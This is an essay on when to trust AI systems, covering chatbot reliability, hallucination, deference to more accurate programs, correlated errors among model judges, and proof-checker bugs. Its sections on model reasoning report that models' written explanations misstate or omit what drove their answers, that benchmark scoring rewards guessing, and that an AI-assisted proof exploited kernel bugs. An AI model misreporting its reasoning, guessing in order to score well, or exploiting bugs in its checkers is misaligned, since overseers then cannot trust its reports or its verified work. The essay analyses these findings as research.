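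Bell's conditions suggest that our default trust in human testimony does not automatically extend to machines. Reid based that trust on a human tendency to speak the truth, and there is no reason to assume that a program has one. Burge's acceptance principle covers any apparently rational source, so it might extend to a chatbot. But under that principle a reason for doubt can override the default, and someone who knows that fluent programs can be badly wrong has such a reason.

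Iizuka considers whether users could get by with an unreliable source if they filtered its answers. Suppose a fraction a of the answers is true, and a user correctly sorts true answers from false ones with probability b. The probability that an answer she believes is true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If 60% of a chatbot's answers are true and a user correctly sorts 90% of its answers into true and false, about 93% of the answers she accepts will be true. That share falls to 69% if she sorts only 60% correctly, and to 60% if her sorting is no better than chance. Iizuka leaves open how well people can filter chatbots' answers. False answers may lack the signs that people look for in each other, and users who half-consciously treat a program as a person may look for the wrong signs.

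An adult who uses a chatbot usually has some evidence of how reliable it is, from her own experience or from published tests, so she seldom needs to trust it by default. She can consider how often it is right about the kind of question she is asking. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge but fail internalist ones. That argument concerns the chatbot's own grounds, so the user's belief can still meet an internalist standard if she has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

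### Magnus on vetting a chatbot's answers

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that five methods people use to assess unfamiliar websites mostly fail for chatbots.

- **Authority.** A chatbot has a model of how people write, not of the world they write about, so Magnus thinks it cannot be an authority.
- **Style.** People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they learned both together. A chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.
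- **Plausible content.** An absurd claim is a reason to reject an answer. But a plausible one is not enough to accept it, because chatbots do not distinguish guesses from assertions.
- **Testing it on what the reader already knows.** ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument in the philosophy of science well, then give a wrong account of the closely related "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis". It once named its originators as James, Popper and Lewis.
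- **Comparing sources.** Asking several chatbots adds little, and someone who also consults traditional sources may not need the chatbot.

Magnus's examples come from 2023, when two lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

The point about style still holds, since better models write even more fluently. The claim about authority is much harder to defend. Magnus argued that a model trained on all kinds of text would mix up playing chess with chatting about it, but Claude has since found much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026. Several independently written kernels accepted the proof, so Claude was doing more than imitating how mathematicians write. Magnus also doubts that a single reliability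 figure would mean much, because accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. That is a good reason to measure accuracy separately for different kinds of question, but not to give up measuring it.

Many current systems search the web, open pages and cite them. Magnus says a genuine citation requires consulting the source, and these systems can do that. A lawyer can now follow a link to see whether the case exists. This gives people a reason to consult a chatbot as well as other sources, because finding the right page can take hours, while checking it may take a minute.

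Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that search and other tools make a language model more convincing but not more knowledgeable. A traditional search engine left users to compare documents, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer, so users can skip the comparison.

A citation can mislead a reader who never opens it. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers they assessed from four assistants. Newer systems may do better. How often a system's citations support its claims matters more to its users than whether it "knows" anything, and anyone can check this on a sample.

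### Why language models guess

When a careful friend answers a question without hesitating, her lack of hesitation is evidence that she knows the answer, because she would have said so if she didn't. Magnus complains that chatbots don't mark their guesses, so their answers lack this evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why chatbots don't mark their guesses in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

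Some of a model's errors begin when it first learns from text. Facts such as an obscure person's birthday follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong at that stage. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

Later training and testing discourage models from admitting ignorance. Most of the tests examined give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right therefore averages p points by guessing and none by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who choose models by such scores therefore favor models that guess.

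Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 50% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

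OpenAI published figures for two of its models alongside the paper. They come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

When the models did answer, o4-mini was right only 24% of the time and GPT-5 thinking mini 46% of the time, although o4-mini would rank first by correct answers alone. These figures come from 2025 models answering deliberately hard questions, so they are a poor guide to how often a current system is wrong in everyday use. But they do show that developers can greatly reduce guessing, which Magnus had doubted. An answer from a model that often declines to answer is better evidence than the same answer from a model that almost never declines.

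### Two uses of a model's reasons

Models often give reasons for their answers, and a reader can treat a reason as an argument for the answer or as a report of how the model reached it. If a model's answer is that 221 is composite because it equals 13 × 17, the reader can do the multiplication, and it doesn't matter whether the model actually used that reason. But suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. Someone who wants to know whether the model relied on the applicant's address needs a true report of how it reached its decision, because confirming that the income is low would not settle this.

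*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation was a good argument for its answer but a false report of how it found that answer. The researchers traced what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

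*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for a model's statements about itself to count as evidence. The words must refer to the state they seem to describe, and that state must help to cause the statement. Šekrst finds that models' claims about consciousness vary with how people phrase the question and show no sign of depending on the model's state. The same conditions apply to the reasons a model gives. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails the second condition, because no such step helped to cause the account.

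In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

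These figures show that a model's failure to mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent. They cover only cases where a hint had changed the answer, so they don't mean that 61–75% of all stated reasons are false. Newer models may also behave differently.

People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. It is therefore better to test a person's or a model's report than to accept it. The bank can change only the applicant's address, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

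## Deferring to a source that is more often right

A program can misreport its reasons and still be right more often than the person using it. Suppose a program that looks for fractures in X-rays is right 95% of the time, and a doctor reading the same X-rays is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the doctor has to decide whether to accept the program's answer or weigh it against what she sees in the X-ray.

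### The pre-emption thesis

In political philosophy, Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's commands replace some of people's own reasons for acting. A driver who accepts the law's authority, for example, stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the chance of a fine. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies the idea to belief. According to her pre-emption thesis, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces her other reasons rather than adding to them. She still has those other reasons, but she no longer uses them to decide what to believe.

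On this view, a person should treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out herself. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* notes that Zagzebski's authorities can be people, objects or even strategies, so the X-ray program could be one.

The strongest argument for pre-emption is Raz's track record argument, which Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes at length before attacking it. It runs roughly like this:

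1. Suppose someone forms her own opinion first, then gives extra weight to the authority's opinion because it is usually better.
2. When she ends up siding with the authority, she makes mistakes only as often as the authority does.
3. When she still overrules the authority, she makes mistakes more often than it does.
4. So she can match the authority's record only if she never overrules it.

For yes-or-no questions, the argument is even stronger than Raz's wording suggests. If the doctor's errors and the program's are independent, 1,000 X-rays will on average divide as follows:

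| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program right | 760 | 190 |
| Program wrong | 40 | 10 |

The doctor and the program disagree about 230 X-rays, and the program is right about 190 of them. The doctor is therefore wrong in 83% of their disagreements, compared with 20% of all X-rays. This contradicts Raz's claim that a person who overrules an authority keeps her usual rate of mistakes in those cases. If the doctor overruled the program in a random half of their disagreements, she would get 875 X-rays right, instead of the 950 she would get right by always deferring to it.

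The 83% depends only a little on the errors being independent. If the two never made a mistake about the same X-ray, the program would be right in 80% of their disagreements. If it made mistakes only on X-rays that she also got wrong, it would be right in every disagreement.

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

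### When to overrule a better judge

The doctor's own reading should still affect how confident she is. She and the program agree on 770 X-rays and are right about 760, or 98.7%. So she should be almost 99% confident in the program's answer when she agrees with it, and 83% confident when she doesn't. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, extends the pre-emption thesis to degrees of belief, and on that version she should adopt the authority's confidence. If the program always reports 95%, adopting its confidence would make her underconfident when they agree and overconfident when they disagree. Her average squared error would be about 0.048, compared with 0.043 if she used both readings.

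In a related argument that Jäger sets out, Katherine Dormandy claims that an authority's belief together with a good reason of one's own can support a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. Defenders of pre-emption reply that this may count the same reason twice, since the authority has probably considered it already. This worry is fair when the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the program were wrong only where the doctor was wrong too, their shared answers would be right 94% of the time, so the doctor's agreement would be no reason for extra confidence.

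None of this gives her a reason to reject the program's answer. For that, she needs some sign that the program is wrong in this case, which she could get in several ways.

She may have information that the program lacks, for example that someone has mixed up two patients' X-rays. Jäger discusses an example from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann in which an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear night and doesn't see it. Constantin and Grundmann accept that the layperson can trust her eyes, but say that the question is then outside the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would also lose authority if the layperson looked up and did see the comet, which would be very odd.

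But having your own reason is not enough. When the philosopher Józef Bocheński was training as a pilot, he carefully calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor climbed into his own plane and left. Bocheński followed him. That was probably wise, because someone who knew the route so well could easily have had good reasons he didn't bother to give.

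The doctor may also recognize a kind of X-ray that the program handles badly, perhaps because it mistakes surgical screws for fractures. Suppose she overrules it in 30 of their 230 disagreements and is right in 20 of those. The number of correct answers then rises from 950 to 960. To improve on the program, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, even though she is right in only 17% of all their disagreements.

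A defender of pre-emption can say that the program is not an authority on X-rays that show screws, so the thesis never applied to them. This saves the thesis but makes it less useful, because the doctor has to use her own knowledge to work out where the thesis applies.

Finally, the source's answer may be absurd. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She thinks the patient can reject this advice because he trusts his judgment that the physician is an authority less than he trusts his belief that nobody should take so many pills. Lackey replies that this is just weighing the physician's word against other evidence. If the patient had set aside everything else he knew about pills, the advice could not seem absurd to him.

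### The total evidence view

Lackey, Dormandy and others defend versions of the total evidence view, on which an expert's word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Lackey compares experts to expert witnesses, who advise a jury but do not dictate its verdict. She adds that the track record argument wouldn't support pre-emption even if people should always follow an authority, because they would do equally well by keeping their other reasons and always letting the authority's word outweigh them.

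She also worries about people who choose bad authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and under pre-emption that person should then ignore any evidence against the leaders. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities if an authority must actually be in a better position to know, but he admits that this doesn't help anyone who has already picked the wrong people to trust. On the total evidence view, the person has a better chance of correcting the mistake, though perhaps not much better if nearly all their evidence comes from the same community.

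The total evidence view seems right about what justifies a belief, but it doesn't specify how much weight a source deserves, and people may weigh evidence badly. Lackey herself describes someone who knows she is bad at recognizing sexist remarks and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighs her colleague's opinion against her own impressions, the bias that distorts those impressions may distort the weighing too, so she would probably do better to take her colleague's word.

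### Lange on deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI systems that are more reliable than their users. He thinks pre-emption looks especially attractive here because such systems can be very accurate and don't get tired. But he argues that the usual objections to it also become stronger:

- Human experts overlook things, and so do AI systems. A system's excellent record may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know.
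- People can get stuck with a bad authority. This is harder to notice with an AI system, which may control what its users see and doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a person might.
- Someone who defers gives up her own reasons. A human expert can usually offers others in return, but a doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis may get none.

The point about overlooked evidence is the strongest. Developers can train a system to show doubt by giving calibrated confidence levels or declining to answer. And if a doctor gives up her own reasons, the system's record still gives her a good reason to believe the diagnosis, though it won't help her understand the illness.

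Lange proposes that users defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if

- the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors,
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He calls this a total evidence view, but in ordinary cases it works much like pre-emption. If none of the four conditions holds, the doctor accepts the program's answer even if the bone looks healthy to her. This seems a sensible rule for choosing an answer, but it leaves out how her agreement or disagreement should change her confidence.

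Lange claims that his view has three advantages: it keeps experts in practice, gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics or politics, and explains why mistrust of an unproven system is reasonable. Keeping doctors in practice is a good reason for a hospital to have them read X-rays, but it is no evidence that the program is wrong about a particular X-ray. A doctor could stay in practice by writing down her own reading first and still report the program's answer. The argument for oversight works only if people can tell when to overrule a system, and experiments can test whether they can.

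### What happens when people work with AI advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early review, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review compared them using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

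When people were better than the AI on their own, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

The review describes two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that show the difference. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

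| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Tossing a coin to choose between the two answers would give 64% accuracy for the reviews and 77% for the birds. So people chose better than chance in both tasks, but for the reviews they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. For the birds, at least one of the two answers would be right about 95% of the time if the errors were independent, and people came close to that with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

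Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at generative AI, which includes chatbots, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank this effect to −0.20.

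AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, and the three researchers made only small checks. A model from another company rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, spreads or sample sizes. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the combinations, because whichever side scored higher alone in a small experiment was probably a little lucky, but that seems unlikely to explain a loss of this size.

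Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This makes sense, because a person who does only the part she is better at never has to decide whether to overrule the AI on the rest. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments.

Medical trials show that people can gain little from using a source that is more accurate than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, who each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Researchers randomly gave some of them a language model as well as their usual resources. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage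 points higher than the physicians without it.

Less experienced people often gain much more than experts from a model's advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 randomized trial with 68 medical students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, a model's standard advice raised physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 11.8, so the true effect could be zero or quite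 large.

People also follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience protected them only partly. This doesn't show that they deferred too much. A doctor who always accepted the fracture program's answer would score 0% on the cases it got wrong but still be right 95% of the time overall. Whether the radiologists trusted the advice too much depends on how often such advice is wrong in practice.

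The same review describes recruiters who read resumes less carefully when they had a better AI, and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Deference hurt their results, presumably because they had something to add to the AI's judgment and stopped adding it.

The evidence so far suggests that human review tends to improve a machine's results when the reviewers are better at the task than the machine, and to make results worse when they are not. If AI keeps improving, review will probably make results worse on more and more tasks, unless reviewers know something the machine doesn't or take over a separate part of the work. But these findings are averages over very different experiments, so a hospital needs to check whether review helps with its own doctors and program.

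When a doctor makes a decision, the hospital can't yet know whether she and an AI program together do better than either alone. Ferrario and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate this until the right answers are known. They add that a combination can beat both and still be poor, or gain too little to justify the extra time. But the hospital can record the doctor's reading before she sees the program's, then her final answer, and later what was wrong with the patient. If she overruled the program 30 times and was right 20 times, that is fairly good evidence that she should keep doing so in such cases. Someone whose overrulings were no better than coin tosses would be right at least 20 times out of 30 only about 5% of the time.

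## Independent checks and circular ones

A hospital that doubts its X-ray program could buy a second program and accept a reading only when the two agree. This helps only to the extent that the programs make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each pass one false claim in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both pass one false claim in a million. If the second errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, both pass six in 10,000, which is not much better than the ten in 10,000 that one checker would pass.

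If both checkers pass every true claim, a pass from the first multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1,000. A pass from an independent second checker multiplies them by another 1,000, but a pass from the dependent one multiplies them by less than 1.7.

Two good checkers agree about most claims because both are right, so agreement alone does not show that their errors are dependent. Their errors are dependent if the second checker is more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong.

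### Witnesses who have talked

Suppose two witnesses each report the license number of a car that left an accident, and each has a 70% chance of remembering it correctly. If they misremember independently, two wrong numbers have perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of matching. The witnesses then agree on the right number 49% of the time and on a wrong one about 0.009% of the time, so a number they agree on is almost certainly right.

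Now suppose the two witnesses talked before giving their statements, and that half the time the second repeats what the first said. A number they agree on is then right only about 80% of the time. If the second witness always repeats the first, the second statement adds no evidence, and the number is right 70% of the time.

Witnesses can also share an error without talking to each other. If both saw the car in heavy rain, both may have misread a B on its license plate as an 8. This is harder for an investigator to discover, because each can truthfully say that nobody influenced their statement.

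### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models can share sources of error because companies train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, their answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

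These figures show only how often the models' wrong answers match, not how often one model is wrong when another is. Some matches may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

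Newer models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user who saw only the votes could not have known which model to believe.

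In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models as judges picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each item left the correlation between the strong models' errors almost unchanged on that test, which suggests that they didn't share errors simply because good judges fail only on the hardest items.

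### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. As k grows, this approaches 1/r, so adding judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

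*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models would never raise that above 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labeling products in online shops, found much the same for a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations.

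| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last column measures information and doesn't predict how accurate a panel's verdicts will be. Three strong judges worth 1.4 votes can easily be more accurate than ten weak ones worth 3.5.

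In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli estimated that if the nine judges had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

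Unanimous verdicts were the most misleading. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Using models from different companies helped less than one might expect. Claude and Gemini had the most closely matched errors of any two judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made the panel's errors slightly more alike. Human panels did better, with ten people equivalent to between four and six independent judges. But that comparison favors people because the answer key was the majority of human opinions, so any mistake that most people make counted as correct.

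Panels can help. The one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, whose errors were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models share few errors. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so the most independent panel wasn't the most accurate.

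### Bootstrapping

A check has no value at all if the source is checking itself. Philosophers discuss this mostly through an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out in detail. Roxanne's car has a gas gauge that is in fact very reliable. She has no evidence of this, but she believes whatever the gauge reads. She then reasons as follows:

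1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see that it does.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.
4. She repeats this on many other days, with other readings, and the gauge is right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and her inductive reasoning are all reliable. On a simple version of Goldman's theory, each step and the conclusion are therefore justified. But she has not checked anything. Vogel concluded that a theory that allows this reasoning, which he called bootstrapping, must be wrong.

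Her test of the gauge could not have failed. If the needle had been stuck on "full", she would have believed every day that the tank was full and recorded another success. Because a broken gauge would have passed as easily as a good one, the likelihood ratio of her perfect record is 1. Thomas Reid similarly said that it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects many theories besides reliabilism. It arises whenever a theory allows people to learn things from a source before they know that the source is reliable, because they can then use what they have learned to certify the source. The obvious remedy is to require that they know about its reliability first. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, explains why this is dangerous in the case of perception. It seems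 that

- nobody can justifiably believe what they perceive without first being justified in believing that perception is reliable, and
- nobody can be justified in believing that perception is reliable without first justifiably believing some of what they perceive.

If both are true, perception never justifies anything. This is a version of the ancient problem of the criterion, in which people need a test to tell true beliefs from false ones but need some true beliefs to choose the test.

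Many philosophers reject the first claim and try to explain what else is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. One explanation is that her reasoning could never persuade someone who doubted the gauge, since a doubter would reject step 2. Another is that it could not remove a defeater. If a mechanic had told Roxanne that the gauge was faulty, for example, more readings from it would not rebut him. Both points are correct, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Roxanne has no doubts about the gauge and no mechanic has warned her about it. She doesn't know whether the gauge is reliable, and it still seems that she can't find out this way.

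Others say that beliefs support one another as a group, so Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and about the gauge become justified together. James Van Cleve objected that she would still go through exactly the same steps, so she would reach the conclusion just as easily.

A third group rejects the second claim. They say people are entitled to assume, without any evidence, that perception is reliable. This avoids the circle, but its defenders need to explain why the entitlement covers eyesight and not gas gauges or crystal balls.

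In practice, it seems best to ask whether an unreliable source would probably fail the check, which would make it a severe test in Mayo's sense. This standard rules out Roxanne's procedure but still allows some uses of a source to test itself. If she read the gauge twice in one minute and got "full" and then "empty", she would learn that something was wrong with it. Steady readings are therefore weak evidence against a loose needle, but no evidence against a stuck one.

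### Alston on circles nobody can avoid

Roxanne could easily check her fuel gauge independently by running the tank dry, putting in a measured five gallons and looking at the needle. Alston (1986) argued in *Epistemic Circularity* that some sources may have no such outside check.

His main example is sense perception. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window because she sees one, and a friend wants to check. He can look for himself, but then he is relying on perception too. He could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photographs, or at the output of any instrument that reads them. Successful predictions based on perception don't help either, because people have to look to see whether a prediction came true.

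Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are basic. He admits he has not proved this, since he has not examined every possible argument.

Arguments of this kind don't use their conclusion, "perception is reliable", as a premise, but a person can defend the premises only by relying on perception. Alston called this epistemic circularity and argued that it doesn't prevent an argument from justifying its conclusion. If perception is reliable, and people don't have to establish that first, they can justifiably believe the premises and infer the conclusion from them.

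Alston also saw that it is little comfort to be told that if a source is reliable, its record will show that it is. A crystal-ball gazer can say the same of her ball just as truly. In 1993 he called this "a stone instead of bread", because people who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell good sources from bad ones.

He seems right that some circularity is unavoidable, but perception has better support than the crystal ball. A person's sight and touch could have disagreed constantly, and predictions based on what she saw could have failed. Because this mostly didn't happen, she has evidence against many ways her senses might have been unreliable, though not against a demon who keeps all her experiences consistent. The circularity of basic sources also doesn't justify trusting a gauge, a witness or a computer program solely on the basis of its own output or testimony, since other sources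 can check all of these.

### A false disproof that passed two kernels

Proof assistants are a good test of these ideas because their users rely heavily on independent checks. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes three main ways to guard against errors in a program that checks proofs: testing it, having someone write another version independently, and proving it correct. Carneiro thinks testing is weakest against the rare bugs that let a false theorem through, because they tend to occur in situations the developer never thought of.

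In July 2026, two independently written proof-checking kernels accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 becomes 3, then 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof on July 25 as Lean code produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent kernel.

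Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Nanoda never had the official kernel's bug, and its own bug was already fixed in the latest version, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kiran Gopinathan reported the official kernel's bug on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

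The bugs were independent in the sense that neither made the other more likely. An honest author's mistake is extremely unlikely to trigger both. But the one-in-a-million chance in the two-checker example applies to accidental false claims, and someone who knows where the bugs are can trigger both on the first attempt. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

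A third checker, Lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant part of it was ported from the kernel's code. Its agreement with the kernel on that point was therefore not independent evidence that the kernel was correct.

The episode is still a poor argument against using several kernels. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel and found several, all of which Nanoda caught. But users need current versions of kernels that aren't copied from one another.

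By late November, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, listed 36 of them in languages ranging from Rust to COBOL. It runs them on 97 invalid proofs, among other tests. Six of the checkers, written in five different languages, wrongly accept the same invalid proof, so the 36 can't all be counted as independent checks.

### Kernels that come with a proof

After the July bug, Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, tried to build a checker with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

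*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the result, con-leche, as the first kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be interpreted as statements about sets that are all true. No interpretation makes a contradiction true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof.

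Claude also found much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that con-leche later helped to check. The official kernel accepted both proofs, so nobody has to take Claude's word for either, and this isn't a case of a model checking its own work.

Someone who trusts con-leche because the official kernel accepted its proof, and trusts the official kernel because con-leche agrees with it, is reasoning in a circle. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. But this circle is much less serious than Roxanne's, for two reasons. First, the official kernel could have rejected con-leche's proof, and con-leche could reject theorems that the official kernel accepts. Second, the official kernel has other support, including years of use and its agreement with nanoda. Kernels that share no code with the official one can also check con-leche's proof,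 which makes it less likely that a bug let it through. Con-leche accepting its own proof would add very little support.

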